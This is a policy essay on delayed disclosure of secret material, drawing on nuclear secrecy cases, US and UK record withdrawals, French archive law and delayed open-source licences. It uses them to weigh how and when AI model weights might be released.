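In February 1979 *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine, sent the Energy Department an article on how the hydrogen bomb works and asked officials to check its technical accuracy. The writer, Howard Morland, was a freelancer with no security clearance, according to Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy*. The magazine's editor hoped to show that nuclear secrecy was oppressive and ineffective. Officials replied that a significant portion of the article was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

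In *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, the defendants argued that the information was already public. The judge (Warren, 1979) accepted that some of it was, but found that the article also contained vital concepts he could not find in public sources. He added that it takes skill to recognise which scattered facts matter. His example was the physicist G. I. Taylor, who calculated the yield of the first nuclear explosion from a photograph in *Life* magazine, which hardly any other readers could have done.

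Warren feared that the article would help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and get the hydrogen bomb sooner. He did not think it would let anyone build one in a basement, because that takes a large industry and many scientists. In March he barred the magazine from publishing the restricted material, and he believed no American court had issued an order like this before.

The defendants then pointed to two government reports in the library at Los Alamos, the weapons laboratory. Officials had declassified them by mistake and left them on open shelves for several years. Both sides agreed that one report revealed all the concepts the government called the essential secret of the bomb. In June Warren still kept the ban in place. He could not tell whether foreign scientists or agents had read the reports, and he held that an accidental release did not legally put them in the public domain.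 He dismissed recent press articles as vague and speculative.

His ruling on the reports may be legally sound, but it doesn't settle whether the ban had any practical effect. If a foreign government had copied the reports, the ban wasn't keeping them secret from that government.

No higher court decided the case. The government dropped it after others published essentially the same information, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. Courts have never settled whether the born-secret rule is constitutional, though Wellerstein writes that the appeals judges had been leaning towards the view that it might not be.

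Public availability therefore weakened the case for secrecy gradually. While the facts were scattered, a reader still had to find and connect them, and Warren was right that this can be hard. But a freelance writer had done it, which is good evidence that a government weapons program could too. Once somebody had published an equivalent account, a ban on Morland's article could no longer keep the information from anyone. Readers had also learned from the lawsuit which account the government took seriously. Wellerstein observes that Morland's account is now the standard public picture of the hydrogen bomb because the attempt to censor it seemed to validate it.

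### The cost of having no date

The best argument for indefinite closure is that a bomb design that worked in 1955 would still work today. To set an opening date, officials would have to predict decades ahead when a design would become harmless, and they could not undo a mistake. Supporters of a separate legal category argue that the bomb is a unique threat to humanity (D'Agostino, 2021).

Critics reply that secrecy does little to stop the spread of nuclear weapons and has stifled public debate about them, a case set out in The National Interest's *Is Nuclear Secrecy Worth the Costs?* It is unclear from the historical record whether secrecy slowed the spread. In 1979, more than 25 years after the first test, only five countries had a hydrogen bomb, but the size of the industry required may explain that better than secrecy does.

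The argument for indefinite closure is much weaker for information other than designs and production methods. Between 1993 and 1997 Hazel O'Leary, then energy secretary, released a complete list of American nuclear tests with their yields, and the size of the country's stocks of weapons-grade plutonium and highly enriched uranium. Secrecy News points out that historians, environmentalists and arms controllers each wanted different secrets. Much of the remaining technical data either interested none of them or was material everyone agreed the government should withhold. Officials could therefore satisfy many historians without releasing weapon designs.

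That release depended on O'Leary, and her successors were more cautious. By 2001 the U.S. Department of Energy expected few new declassifications. It marked the 2002 edition of its list "Official Use Only". The public got that edition only in 2009, after a freedom of information request described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* (2009). In 2018 the department dropped a required annual report, saying it had received only one request for it since 1997.

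The page-by-page checks for stray Restricted Data in old files also delay historians of other subjects. Someone studying the diplomacy of the 1960s may wait years for a file that turns out to contain no nuclear secrets.

Congress could reduce these costs by setting a deadline for releasing historical facts such as old warhead totals, but not weapon designs. In 2014 the Federation of American Scientists made a more modest proposal, that the government routinely publish the size of the arsenal. Officials rejected it that December.

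## What happens when released material is taken back?

Governments can remove paper records from open shelves, but they can't recover every copy readers have made. Between 1999 and 2006, American agencies withdrew at least 25,315 public records, and auditors found no clear justification for withdrawing more than a third of those they sampled. Britain withdrew about 74,000 nuclear files in 2018 and had returned over 70,000 of them by October 2025. American agencies may now reclassify properly released information only if, among other conditions, they can reasonably recover it without drawing attention to it, which would almost never be possible with published AI weights.

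### The missing documents

In December 2005 the intelligence historian Matthew Aid noticed that dozens of documents he had copied years earlier were missing from the open shelves of the US National Archives, according to a *New York Times* story republished by History News Network. Aid (2006), in *Declassification in Reverse*, reported that the CIA and other agencies had been searching the public files since 1999. They had removed about 9,500 documents, or 55,500 pages, and left withdrawal notices in their place.

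Some of the missing documents looked more embarrassing than dangerous. One was a 1950 intelligence estimate that called Chinese intervention in the Korean War "not probable in 1950", 12 days before Chinese forces crossed into North Korea. Historians had written about this failure at length before an agency withdrew the estimate in 2001. Other papers were about the State Department's purchases of maps and foreign periodicals, and some had already appeared in the department's published history of American foreign policy.

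The American Historical Association reported that Allen Weinstein, then Archivist of the United States, suspended the searches of records that were already open and ordered an audit. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) identified ten separate searches. In about 40% of cases, the searching agency believed that someone had released its secrets without permission, and in the rest it wanted a different agency to check the record.

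The auditors examined 1,353 records from six of the searches. They counted a withdrawal as justified if at least some of the information in the record clearly met the standard for staying classified.

| Search | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Justified | Doubtful | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force, from 2002 | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department intelligence files, 2000–01 | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
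| Energy Department, referrals to other agencies, from 1999 | 2,164 | None | – | – | – |
| Kennedy library, two searches, 2002–05 | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, other collections, two searches, 2000–03 | 780 | None | – | – | – |
| George H. W. Bush library, 2002 | 318 | None | – | – | – |
| CIA, source files of an online collection, 2005 | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), Eisenhower library, 2002 | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

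### How the searches spread

The searches began after the archive's lawyers noticed in 1999 that 55 boxes of State Department intelligence files, open since 1995, contained sensitive papers. Reviewers had marked the documents with ambiguous letters. "D" could mean "deny" or "declassified", and "R" could mean "release" or "refer". As a result, archivists had mistakenly opened some records that the State Department and the CIA wanted closed, and closed some that they wanted open.

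The CIA then searched the boxes several times, more broadly each time. Its early searches picked out about half of the records it eventually withdrew. It proposed to keep less than 1% of these entirely secret, black out parts of 68% and release 32%. In the end it withheld all of them, plus a similar number of unclassified records. The CIA acknowledged that it had removed harmless records to conceal which ones were sensitive.

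Withdrawing unclassified papers had some logic, because a withdrawal notice shows readers where to look, and extra notices make it harder to tell which papers are sensitive. The CIA had also considered closing all 55 boxes, which would have hidden even more. But the archive's staff assumed that everything the CIA withdrew was classified, and some people who had requested the unclassified papers under freedom of information law were still waiting up to four years later. The repeated searches also destroyed the original order of the documents in many of the boxes.

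After that experience, the National Archives wanted firmer procedures for any future search. It signed a classified agreement with the CIA in 2001 and a similar one with the Air Force in 2002, hoping to speed up the searches and minimize withdrawals. But because the agreements were secret, its officials could not tell researchers even which agencies were involved. Aid found that from October 2001 the boxes carried labels attributing the review to "Records of Concern", a separate program to find material that might help terrorists. By 2006 everyone involved accepted that the agreements should never have been classified, and Weinstein ruled out signing any more.

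The Air Force intended its search to protect a particular set of intelligence sources and methods, but only 4,449 of its 17,702 withdrawals, about a quarter, were for that purpose. It withdrew another 2,263 records for the Energy Department and roughly 10,990 because they might contain secrets belonging to more than 20 other bodies. The auditors found that agencies were more likely to withdraw a record wrongly when the supposed secret belonged to another body.

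The search for nuclear weapons data was separate. It was required by the 1998 law, which covered files already open to the public as well as the page-by-page checks of unopened files. By 2006 Energy Department staff had re-examined more than 35 million pages. They reported their nuclear withdrawals to Congress, so the auditors left those out of the table. The table's 2,164 records are other documents the staff flagged during the search, most of which were not in the reports to Congress. The auditors still thought these public reports were a useful model for the other searches, about which nothing had been published.

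### How many withdrawals were justified?

The auditors judged 64% of the sampled withdrawals justified, 24% clearly wrong and 12% doubtful. Weinstein said in a press release (National Archives, 2006) that more than one in three of the withdrawn documents "should not have been tampered with", which counts all the doubtful cases as mistakes.

The 24% figure probably exaggerates the share of harmless records. The auditors counted all 134 of FEMA's withdrawals as wrong on procedural grounds, because FEMA had properly declassified the records in 1994 and the rules in 2002 did not allow anyone to reclassify them, however sensitive they were. Excluding FEMA's records, the share that was clearly wrong falls to about 15%. The auditors also sampled the CIA's State Department search much more heavily than the far larger Air Force search. Weighting each sampled search by the number of records withdrawn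 gives roughly 71% justified, 17% doubtful and 12% clearly wrong. These figures are approximate, because the auditors were short of time and often had to take the next available box.

But a record could easily pass the auditors' test for a justified withdrawal. In the CIA's 2005 search, about 45% of the justified withdrawals passed only because an otherwise unclassified document contained a CIA official's name. Nearly all of these involved one of two names, one of which the CIA had already declassified. At the Kennedy library, 98% of the sampled withdrawals counted as justified. Yet when agencies examined the 405 records identified in the library's first search, they cleared 319 for release in full. It may still have been reasonable to check those records.

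### The agencies' case

The agencies denied that they had reclassified anything. The Federation of American Scientists noted their view that the withdrawn records had never been properly declassified and so had remained classified. The rules support this in principle, because one agency can't declassify another's secrets. Leaving a wrongly released paper available would also prolong the disclosure. A CIA representative told the State Department's historical advisers in 2003 that the agency would stand by its own mistakes but wanted a chance to review documents that others had released.

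The audit largely supports the agencies' account of how the errors arose. Reviewers in the 1990s often failed to recognise other agencies' secrets, especially in the first years of the 25-year rule. But the agencies didn't always check who had authorised a release. Of the 254 records the CIA withdrew in 2005, it had apparently released 28 itself in response to freedom of information requests. Those 28 and FEMA's 134 make up almost all the improper reclassifications the auditors identified.

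Even when an agency could legally withdraw a record, doing so might achieve very little. The CIA's 2005 search began after a researcher's collection of declassified documents appeared on the internet. CIA staff read about 50,000 pages at the archive and removed the 254 records, but this did not affect the copies online. Archivists warned Air Force reviewers that withdrawing documents that were widely available elsewhere would be "self-defeating".

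Withdrawing a record can also do harm. The auditors pointed out that a 50-year-old memo usually has no obvious bearing on current security, and that removing it creates one. They criticised agencies for often considering only whether they could keep a record classified, and seldom whether doing so would help.

### When may an agency reclassify?

President Clinton's 1995 order banned agencies from reclassifying information after its proper release. George W. Bush relaxed the ban in March 2003. The current rule, section 1.7(c) of the White House's 2009 order, allows reclassification but sets stricter conditions than Bush did. The agency head must approve each document's reclassification in writing, on the grounds that it is necessary to prevent "significant and demonstrable damage" to national security. The agency must promptly report the decision to the National Security Advisor and the director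 of the Information Security Oversight Office. If the document was already available to the public at the National Archives, the Archivist suspends access until the director decides whether to approve the reclassification. If the director rejects it, the agency can appeal to the president.

The most demanding condition is the recoverability test, which requires that the agency be able to recover the information reasonably and "without bringing undue attention" to it. Bush's version required only reasonable recovery. The two requirements can conflict, because officials have to contact the people who hold copies, which shows those people which document matters. A file that one historian has read might still pass the test, but a document on a public website almost certainly would not.

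The test also applies to the information in a document, not just the physical copies. If a historian has printed the key paragraph of a memo in a book, locking up every copy of the memo would not recover that information.

Section 1.7(c) covers only information released under proper authority, so under that rule alone agencies could still have argued that a release was unauthorised. The auditors wanted the same safeguards for both kinds of withdrawal because they are hard to tell apart in practice. The National Archives now lists formal withdrawals in its *Quarterly Report of Withdrawals of Previously Declassified Records*. Agencies formally withdrew 55 records between May 2006 and October 2015 and none from then until the end of 2024. Publicity may have deterred them, but they may also have had fewer mistakes to correct because they had improved their training since the 1990s.

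### Britain's nuclear files

British departments can recall their records much more easily. Under section 4(6) of the Public Records Act 1958, a department may take back a file it sent to the archive, for purposes that include official business and review. It does not have to give a reason, according to The National Archives' *Access status of ES/DEFE files*.

The National Archives confirmed that the Ministry of Defence asked it in July 2018 to close the whole ES series, the records of Britain's nuclear weapons establishment. In November the ministry made the same request for the AB series, on atomic energy. Researchers got no warning. *Access denied*, a *Guardian* report reprinted in the South China Morning Post, describes papers dating from 1939 to the 1980s, including reports on bomb tests and the private papers of the physicist John Cockcroft. Readers who looked for them online found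 only a message that access was under review.

A minister told Parliament that the files had been "temporarily withdrawn" for a security review and that people could meanwhile request them under freedom of information law, according to the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament's *Deidre Brock MP raises questions on Britain's nuclear weapons archive files*. But in the ICO decision *Ministry of Defence* (2020), the Information Commissioner let the ministry refuse a request for some of the files because answering it would be too much work, though she criticised the ministry for taking too long to say which files it held. Since January 2021 the ministry has applied the same test of burden to every request for the withdrawn files.

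The government has said little about what prompted the review. In a statement to Parliament, *Nuclear Test Veterans*, Murrison (2024) referred to "emerging national security considerations" and denied that the review was connected to the test veterans' complaints.

The ministry divided the review into five stages. It began with the quickest checks and left the in-depth review until last:

| Stage | What reviewers considered | Files returned |
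|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two series unlikely to contain relevant information | About 38,000 in stages 1 to 3 |
| 2 | The original classification of selected files | Included above |
| 3 | The date of each file | Included above |
| 4 | The title of each file | About 29,000 |
| 5 | The contents of about 9,000 remaining files | Over 5,200 by October 2025 |

The first three stages were complete by July 2021 (Ministry of Defence, *Review of nuclear archive records update*, 2021) and the fourth by November (*Review of nuclear archive records*, 2021). Reading the remaining files took much longer. Stage 5 had released just over 1,300 files by January 2024 (*Review of nuclear archive records update*, 2024). The total returned was over 70,000 by October 2025, more than seven years after the first withdrawal (*Review of nuclear archive records*, 2025). If stage 5 continued at the same pace, it would finish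 around the middle of 2027.

So at least nine in ten of the withdrawn files did not need to stay closed. The ministry could have left the least sensitive series open, since it later cleared tens of thousands of files without reading them in depth. But one advantage of withdrawing everything at once was that nobody could tell which files worried the reviewers. In 2000 the CIA had also wanted to hide which files concerned it, though the British government at least admitted that it was withdrawing whole series.

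Withdrawing a whole series hides which of its files are sensitive, but this protection weakens as files are reopened. The National Archives' *List of Closed ES Records at TNA* (2024) covers 648 records in one weapons series. All those the archive held had been open before 2018, except three extracts containing personal information. By the end of April 2024 the ministry had cleared 421 of the 648. Anyone could identify the 227 still under review by comparing the archive's two lists, so a foreign intelligence service that had copied the series earlier would know which files to read first.

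The British government can also recall files outside this review. In May 2025 the Ministry of Defence recalled several files on British nuclear tests in Australia from a different series, DEFE, and they became unavailable six days after the request. The archive confirmed that these files were not part of the nuclear review and that the ministry had given no reason for recalling them.

### Could a developer take back published weights?

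Two developers have removed models they had published, but copies of both stayed in circulation. In April 2024, a Microsoft research team released the weights of WizardLM-2, a family of language models, and quickly took them down because it had skipped a required test for toxic output. Users had already downloaded the weights, and some reposted them. In August 2024, Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. A copy remained available on the same site.

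Neither release would pass the recoverability test. Microsoft's team acted quickly and still could not recover the files. Neither developer was responding to a proven danger, so they may not have tried as hard as possible. A company with a stronger reason could send legal demands to the large websites that host copies, but it couldn't search private computers. Its demands would also alert anyone looking for a dangerous model that this one existed.

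Removing a released model still makes it harder to find, and people who download an unofficial copy can't be sure nobody has tampered with it. This might put off a casual user, but it would do much less to stop someone who wanted to use the model to cause harm, because that person would have good reason to keep a copy or look for one.

Paper records are easier to take back than model weights because many files have few readers. If nobody has ordered a file since it opened, the archive still has the only public copy and can close it without losing control of the contents. Even a historian who has seen the file may have copied only a few pages. But anyone who downloads a model's weights has a complete working copy, and a modified version shared under a different name is even harder to trace.

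This difference affects how many mistakes a release policy can tolerate. The designers of the American 25-year rule accepted that reviewers would miss some sensitive records, partly because most records become less damaging with age. Agencies declassified over a billion pages in about ten years and later withdrew some 25,000 records, many of them harmless. A developer has far fewer models to assess, but one wrong decision would release all of a model's abilities, including ones its testers had missed.

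A developer should therefore assume, before publishing a model's weights, that it will not be able to take them back. If it is unsure whether publication is safe, it can keep the weights and let people use the model on the developer's computers. It could end that access if it discovered a problem, although it could not take back answers that users had already saved.

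## Should opening depend on a date, an event or a review?

An event is usually a better trigger than a date when nobody can predict how long a record will stay dangerous, provided an outsider can check whether the event has happened. Dates work well for dangers that fade on a rough schedule, such as the awkwardness of releasing an official's advice while they are still in post. A review can consider anything, but somebody has to carry it out. In 2021 France replaced a fifty-year date with events for some military and intelligence files, but some of those events are so vague that they amount to reviews without a timetable.

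### Events in the American order

Under the White House's 2009 order, an official who classifies information may choose an event instead of a date, but the event normally has to fall within the same time limits. An agency that wants to keep information classified past 25 years faces a stricter test and must give the Appeals Panel either a date or "a specific and independently verifiable event". ISOO repeated this requirement to agencies in September 2025. Independent verification matters because the exemption may last for decades, by which time the people who wrote it will have retired. "The army withdraws its last missile of this type" would probably qualify, since an archivist could confirm it without asking whoever wanted the secret kept. An agency could not use "the information is no longer sensitive", because someone would still have to judge whether it was.

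The order doesn't require anyone to watch for the event. If nobody notices it, the information normally stays classified until the next deadline, at 50 years. Foreign nuclear information has no such deadline and could stay classified indefinitely if officials never declassify the comparable American data.

### Counting from a death or a departure

A closure period can also start with an event. Under the Presidential Records Act, the public can request most of a US president's records starting five years after the administration ends, and the president can restrict some categories, including confidential advice, for up to twelve. A memo written on the first day of a two-term presidency therefore normally stays closed for thirteen years, and one written on the last day for five. The date a term ended is public knowledge, and historians can request most of the administration's papers at the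 same time.

Medical files in French archives stay closed until 25 years after the patient's death. If archivists don't know when the patient died, they count 120 years from birth instead, according to *L'essentiel sur… l'article 19 du projet de loi relatif à la prévention* (2021), a briefing from the French Senate's culture committee. The file of someone who died at 70 would then open 25 years later than if the date of death were known. But if opening depended only on that event, the file might never open, because archivists might not learn that the patient had died.

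French presidents and ministers may sign agreements that let them control access to the papers they deposit. According to a 2017 Constitutional Council ruling, reproduced by the Network of Concerned Historians, agreements covering papers deposited since a 2008 law lapse when the signatory dies or when the ordinary closure period ends, whichever comes first.

The Vatican opens its archives one pontificate at a time, and the reigning pope decides when, so opening depends in effect on a review rather than on the end of a pontificate. Pius XII died in October 1958, but researchers first saw the papers of his reign in March 2020, on a date chosen by Pope Francis. The earliest papers were then 81 years old.

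The people concerned can't easily change the date of a death or the end of a term of office to control when their files open. The retirement of an AI model is a worse starting point for a closure period, because the developer chooses when it happens.

### How a date turned into a review in France

French public archives are open at once unless the heritage code sets a closure period. Government deliberations and commercial secrets stay closed for 25 years, counted from the date of the newest document in the file (MSH Mondes, *Article L213-2 du code du patrimoine*, 2020). The period is 50 years for defence secrets and private life, and 75 years for police investigations and court cases. It rises to 100 years for cases involving minors and for defence secrets that could endanger an identifiable person. Anyone can apply to see a file early, but the body that produced it has to agree.

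The fifty-year date for defence secrets conflicted with the criminal code, which makes it a crime to disclose a classified document before it is formally declassified. In 2011 the government instructed archivists to have each such document declassified before showing it to readers, even after fifty years. Many archives ignored this until early 2020, when the government ordered them to comply.

In Times Higher Education's *French historians 'being shut out of state archives'* (2021), Raphaëlle Branche, president of an association of contemporary historians, said that "everything was stopped." One of her students abandoned a master's thesis on the intelligence services in the Algerian war because the documents took so long to arrive. The administration hired temporary staff and began declassifying whole boxes at a time.

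The public rapporteur, who advises France's highest administrative court, the Conseil d'État, reportedly argued that the government had "invented" the restrictions just as files on the Algerian war were opening. Branche was less sure of the motive. She pointed out that most of those files had been available since 2012, and suggested that the government might have been more worried about its nuclear tests in the Sahara. On 2 July 2021 the court annulled the requirement. The Conseil d'État's *Access to classified defence archives must be possible with no prior procedures* explains that the law opened the files when the period expired, and that the prime minister could not add a further condition.

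### The law of 30 July 2021

Four weeks later a new law settled the conflict in the historians' favour for most files. The Journal officiel's *Loi n° 2021-998 du 30 juillet 2021* (2021) ends a document's classification automatically when its closure period ends. In a talk published as Archives de France's *Un an d'actualités juridiques* (2021), Jean-Charles Bédague, an official of the national archives administration, told archivists that the new system would free hundreds of thousands of classified documents.

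The same law lets some technical material stay closed beyond fifty years, whether or not anyone ever classified it:

| Material | Stays closed until | Could an outsider check? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical features of military sites, civil nuclear plants, large dams, embassies and prisons | A published act records that the site, or sites with similar features, are no longer used for that purpose | Partly, but it may be unclear which sites count as similar |
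| Design and use of military equipment on a list that the defence minister revises every year | The armed forces stop using it | Largely, from the list |
| Procedures and technical capabilities of intelligence services | It loses its operational value | No |
| Organisation, use and protection of the nuclear deterrent | It loses its operational value | No |

The extension makes sense because a strict fifty-year rule would open the plans of a dam built in 1970 while the dam was still in use. The Sénat's culture committee accepted that all these subjects needed particular care, but it objected to the triggers, which it called "sliding" deadlines.

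One objection to keeping documents closed until they lost operational value was that researchers could not plan around it. A student with a year to write a thesis would avoid a subject whose files might not open. Another objection was that archivists would have to trace whichever office had inherited responsibility for a document more than fifty years old and ask whether it still had operational value. The office might not reply, and the bill contained no test for deciding. The defence ministry's historical service estimated that the change could affect about a tenth of its archives, some 60,000 documents from 1940 to 1970.

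The committee also worried that an event could trigger opening too early. France's first nuclear reactor, Zoé, shut down in 1976 and officially went out of use in 1978, but its dismantling may not finish until 2034. Its primitive design could still help a malicious group start a nuclear programme, so the committee suggested waiting for the dismantling. Neither event removes the danger, because it comes from the design, which will be just as useful to such a group in 2035.

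In *Limitation de l'accès aux archives publiques*, the Socialist deputy Cécile Untermaier asked the government to reconsider the closures. It declined, replying that they would end when the documents had "objectively" lost all sensitivity. That standard is reasonable for documents about a decommissioned prison, but harder to accept for those about an intelligence method, because the people best placed to judge the method's operational value belong to the service that wants the secrecy.

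The government also pointed to safeguards. Anyone refused early access can go to court, and the judge can read the document. The categories were also narrow, partly because *Amendement n° CL225* (Fuchs and Balanant, 2021) limits the extension to documents whose release would do harm. The two deputies who proposed it had worked on it with archivists and historians. These protections are useful to a historian who already knows which file to ask for and can wait for a judgment.

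Opposition senators challenged the law before the Constitutional Council, arguing that no increase in the terrorist threat justified longer closures. The Council upheld the extension but ruled that it must not apply to information already accessible to the public, according to Law and Pluralism's *French Constitutional Council, No. 2021-822 DC, 30 July 2021*, a university's summary of the case. This exception resembles the "widely known" criterion for American nuclear data, except that American officials only have to weigh public knowledge against other factors. It also comes close to a test of marginal risk. It may be difficult to use, because a reader who hasn't seen a file can't show that its contents are already in print.

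Documents that would help someone design, make, use or locate weapons of mass destruction stay closed permanently, whatever the date or event. The 2021 law extended this ban to radiological weapons. *Accéder aux archives classifiées en France, un parcours du combattant* (Braibant, 2021) quotes Renaud Meltz, a historian who leads research on French nuclear tests in the Pacific, complaining that officials sometimes cite the ban to withhold files on the tests' health effects. A health report wrongly put under a fifty-year closure opens within fifty years, but one wrongly put under the permanent ban stays closed until somebody successfully challenges the decision.

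### How the triggers compare

| | Date | Checkable event | Review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people plan around it? | Yes | Roughly, at best | Only if it has a timetable, and even then the result is uncertain |
| Can outsiders tell when it has arrived? | Yes | Yes, if the event is public | Only if the reviewer announces the decision |
| How could the holder delay opening? | By getting the date changed | By postponing the event or the measurement of it | By refusing, or by never starting |
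| What happens if nobody acts? | The legal closure ends | The material may stay closed | The material stays closed |

Governments can manipulate opening dates. In 2008 the French Parliament raised the closure period for police investigations from 60 years to 75, which temporarily closed files that the public could already read. The 2021 law avoided this for files that were already open. American presidents postponed the first deadline for automatic declassification. But changing a date usually takes a statute or a signed order, which critics can see and attack, while an agency that puts off a review may leave no record of the delay.

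The French law treats "loss of operational value" as an event, but this condition has the weaknesses of a review. Nothing observable happens when a surveillance technique stops being useful, so somebody has to decide that it has. The law doesn't specify who must decide or how often.

### A worked example

Suppose experts think the danger from publishing a model's weights is equally likely to end two, four or eight years after the model's retirement. A four-year closure would then have a one-in-three chance of opening the weights too early, and the same chance of keeping them closed two years longer than necessary. The table compares this rule with others.

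| Rule | Danger ends after 2 years | After 4 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-year date | 2 years late | On time | 4 years early |
| Eight-year date | 6 years late | 4 years late | On time |
| Accurate review every four years | 2 years late | On time | On time |
| Event, detected after a one-year lag | 1 year late | 1 year late | 1 year late |
| Event, wrongly reported after one year | 1 year early | 3 years early | 7 years early |
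| The same error, with a two-year minimum wait | On time | 2 years early | 6 years early |
| Event never reported, with a ten-year ceiling | 8 years late | 6 years late | 2 years late |

Only the eight-year date avoids early opening without anyone reassessing the danger, but it keeps the weights closed for an average of three years and four months too long. Opening them when an event is detected reduces that excess if the detection lag is shorter than three years and four months. It also doesn't depend on the experts' forecast, which is the part of this example that real experts would be least sure of.

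A false report is more serious. Suppose that one time in ten, a faulty test shows after one year that the danger has ended, however long it really lasts. The chance of opening too early is then 10%, much lower than the 33% for a four-year date but higher than the 0% for an eight-year date in this example. So an event trigger is safer than a cautious date only if the measurement is very reliable.

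A minimum wait limits the harm from false reports that the danger has ended. With a two-year minimum, a false report does no harm if the danger ends at two years, and the chance of opening the weights too early falls to about 7%. A four-year minimum cuts that chance to about 3%, but if the danger ends after two years and somebody detects this a year later, the weights have to stay closed for another year.

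The review does well in the table because the example assumes that the reviewers hold it on time and decide correctly. If they don't hold it, or if they always refuse release out of caution, the weights never open.

### Combining triggers

Rules that combine an event with a date have to specify which one prevails. Britain protects the monarch's letters until the later of two dates, so twenty years is the minimum wait. The French agreements on ministers' papers end at the earlier of two dates, so they can't last beyond the statutory limit.

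A rule can use both a date and an event. With a two-year minimum and a ten-year maximum, a model's weights would open in year two if someone reported the event in year one, in year five if someone reported it then, and in year ten if no one ever reported it.

The difficult choice is what should happen when files reach the maximum closure period. For the French files, the Sénat's culture committee proposed a maximum of 75 years. After that, only documents that the responsible service had individually named could stay closed, for ten years at a time, renewable without limit. The national archives administration would approve each extension, after hearing from an independent commission if the document was classified. If the service did nothing, its documents would open without archivists having to request a decision. The final law left out this proposal and set no maximum for these categories.

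The committee's version seems better to me than the one that became law, although a dangerous document would open if a service overlooked it.

A developer with a handful of retired models is unlikely to overlook one. But a mistaken release would be harder to limit, because nobody could recall the weights, and the danger could last longer than eight years. Publishing weights automatically at a ten-year ceiling would therefore carry some of the same risk as a fixed date. A safer ceiling would require someone other than the developer to decide on each model and publish the reasons, with any extension lasting a year or two. This would put less pressure on the developer than automatic opening, and a company that adopted the rule voluntarily could abandon it unless someone outside the company could enforce it.

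## How can a private holder bind itself to a later release?

A company can give a copy of its material to someone else with instructions to release it, grant the public rights that take effect later, or publish an encrypted copy that will become readable in the future. Each is stronger than a promise, because the company may change its mind, be sold or fail before the release date, and no archive law obliges it to release anything. But the most binding arrangements are also the hardest to stop if the material turns out to be dangerous.

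### Escrow

In source-code escrow, a software company deposits a program's human-readable code with an independent agent. A customer can get the code if the company becomes insolvent, stops maintaining the program, or if another condition in the contract is met. Usually only the customer receives it, so ordinary escrow protects the customer but seldom leads to publication.

KDE, a free desktop environment, obtained a similar safeguard for the public. It relied on Qt, a library for building windows and menus, which the company Trolltech owned. *Delayed Open Source Publication* (Schoen, Vasile and Fogel, 2024), a study for the Open Source Initiative, describes the agreements that followed. If Trolltech substantially stopped developing Qt for more than a year, a foundation could release a version under a permissive open-source licence. Later owners of Qt also signed contracts with KDE's non-profit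 body, promising an open-source version within 12 months of any proprietary one.

The foundation never had to use its right, so nobody knows how well it would have stood up in a dispute. But the commitment outlasted several changes of owner, presumably because an outside body had both a legal right and a reason to insist on it.

The conditions in these contracts protect users from being abandoned. They would make poor triggers for publishing AI weights, since a model doesn't become less dangerous when its developer goes bankrupt. Insolvency would be a better reason to move the weights to another custodian than to publish them.

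### Journals that disappear

CLOCKSS, a non-profit archive, keeps copies of academic journals and books but closes them to the public while a publisher still offers them. Under the release clause reproduced in Law Insider's *Release of Archived Content Sample Clauses*, it opens material if the rights holder consents, or if its board finds in good faith that no publisher has offered the material for six consecutive months. The board must first try at least twice to contact the publisher. CLOCKSS's *Access Policy* also requires 75% of the board to vote for release, with no more than two members against, so three members of a board of 20 could block a release that the other 17 wanted.

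CLOCKSS releases material under a Creative Commons licence that allows anyone to republish it, according to its document *Extracting Triggered Content*. Staff leave out articles recorded as retracted or withdrawn. Publishers had requested every release up to the time of that document.

The Japan Institute of Heterocyclic Chemistry took the journal *Heterocycles* offline around the beginning of December 2023, after fifty years of publication, and subscribing libraries lost access to its papers. The institute had joined CLOCKSS in 2011, so the archive held a complete copy. On 11 June 2024, Ross Mounce complained in *Time to update the CLOCKSS?* that the journal was still closed after 193 days. A board member had told him on day 181 that nobody had briefed the board about the closure.

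CLOCKSS opened about 18,000 articles on 25 June 2024, more than three weeks after the six months ended. Chemistry World reported that the institute then took legal action against CLOCKSS. Dave Hansen of the Authors Alliance, a non-profit organisation, speculated that the institute might have been negotiating with another publisher, which would not want free copies in circulation. A third party that agrees to release something against the owner's wishes may therefore need money for legal costs as well as a good contract.

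Portico, a similar archive, opens a title when its publisher closes, discontinues it or stops offering back issues, or when the publisher's website suffers a catastrophic failure lasting more than 90 days. Portico limits this access to libraries, mainly participating ones, except for open-access titles.

Both archives exist to prevent loss, so they treat unavailability as a reason to release what they hold. Every AI model becomes unavailable when its developer fully withdraws it from service. Under a six-month rule like CLOCKSS's, Claude Opus 4's weights would be due for release in December 2026, regardless of what the model could do.

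### Licences that change on a date

Some software companies commit themselves through the licence they attach to a program. The database company MariaDB wrote the Business Source License in 2016. It lets anyone read, copy and modify the code at once, but requires further permission to use it in production, meaning for real work rather than testing. MariaDB's *Business Source License 1.1* (2017) replaces these terms with an open-source licence on a date the company chooses or on the fourth anniversary of a version's first public distribution, whichever comes first. The deadline applies to each version separately, so one published in March 2024 becomes open source by March 2028, and one published a year later by March 2029.

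Schoen and colleagues list sixteen well-known projects that use the licence. Most chose a delay of three or four years, and one chose two. DragonflyDB, a database, chose five, but under the standard text the fourth anniversary would come first.

If a company has already granted the later rights to everyone with a copy, it doesn't have to do anything when the release date arrives. By contrast, Ghostscript's developers used to open each version of their document-processing program after about a year, but somebody had to republish it under the new licence. Stated intentions like this don't always lead to a release.

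A company can still change the terms for later versions. In August 2023 HashiCorp moved Terraform, a tool for managing computing infrastructure, from an open-source licence to the Business Source License. Critics accused the company of a bait-and-switch and used the earlier open-source code to start a rival project, OpenTofu.

Delayed publication might suit an AI developer commercially. Schoen and colleagues think it works best for fast-moving software, where customers pay for the latest features. An old AI model has probably lost most of its commercial value. They also describe a small project, the Poké Classic Framework, that becomes open source if its developer stops running a service based on it. A model might similarly become open when it is retired.

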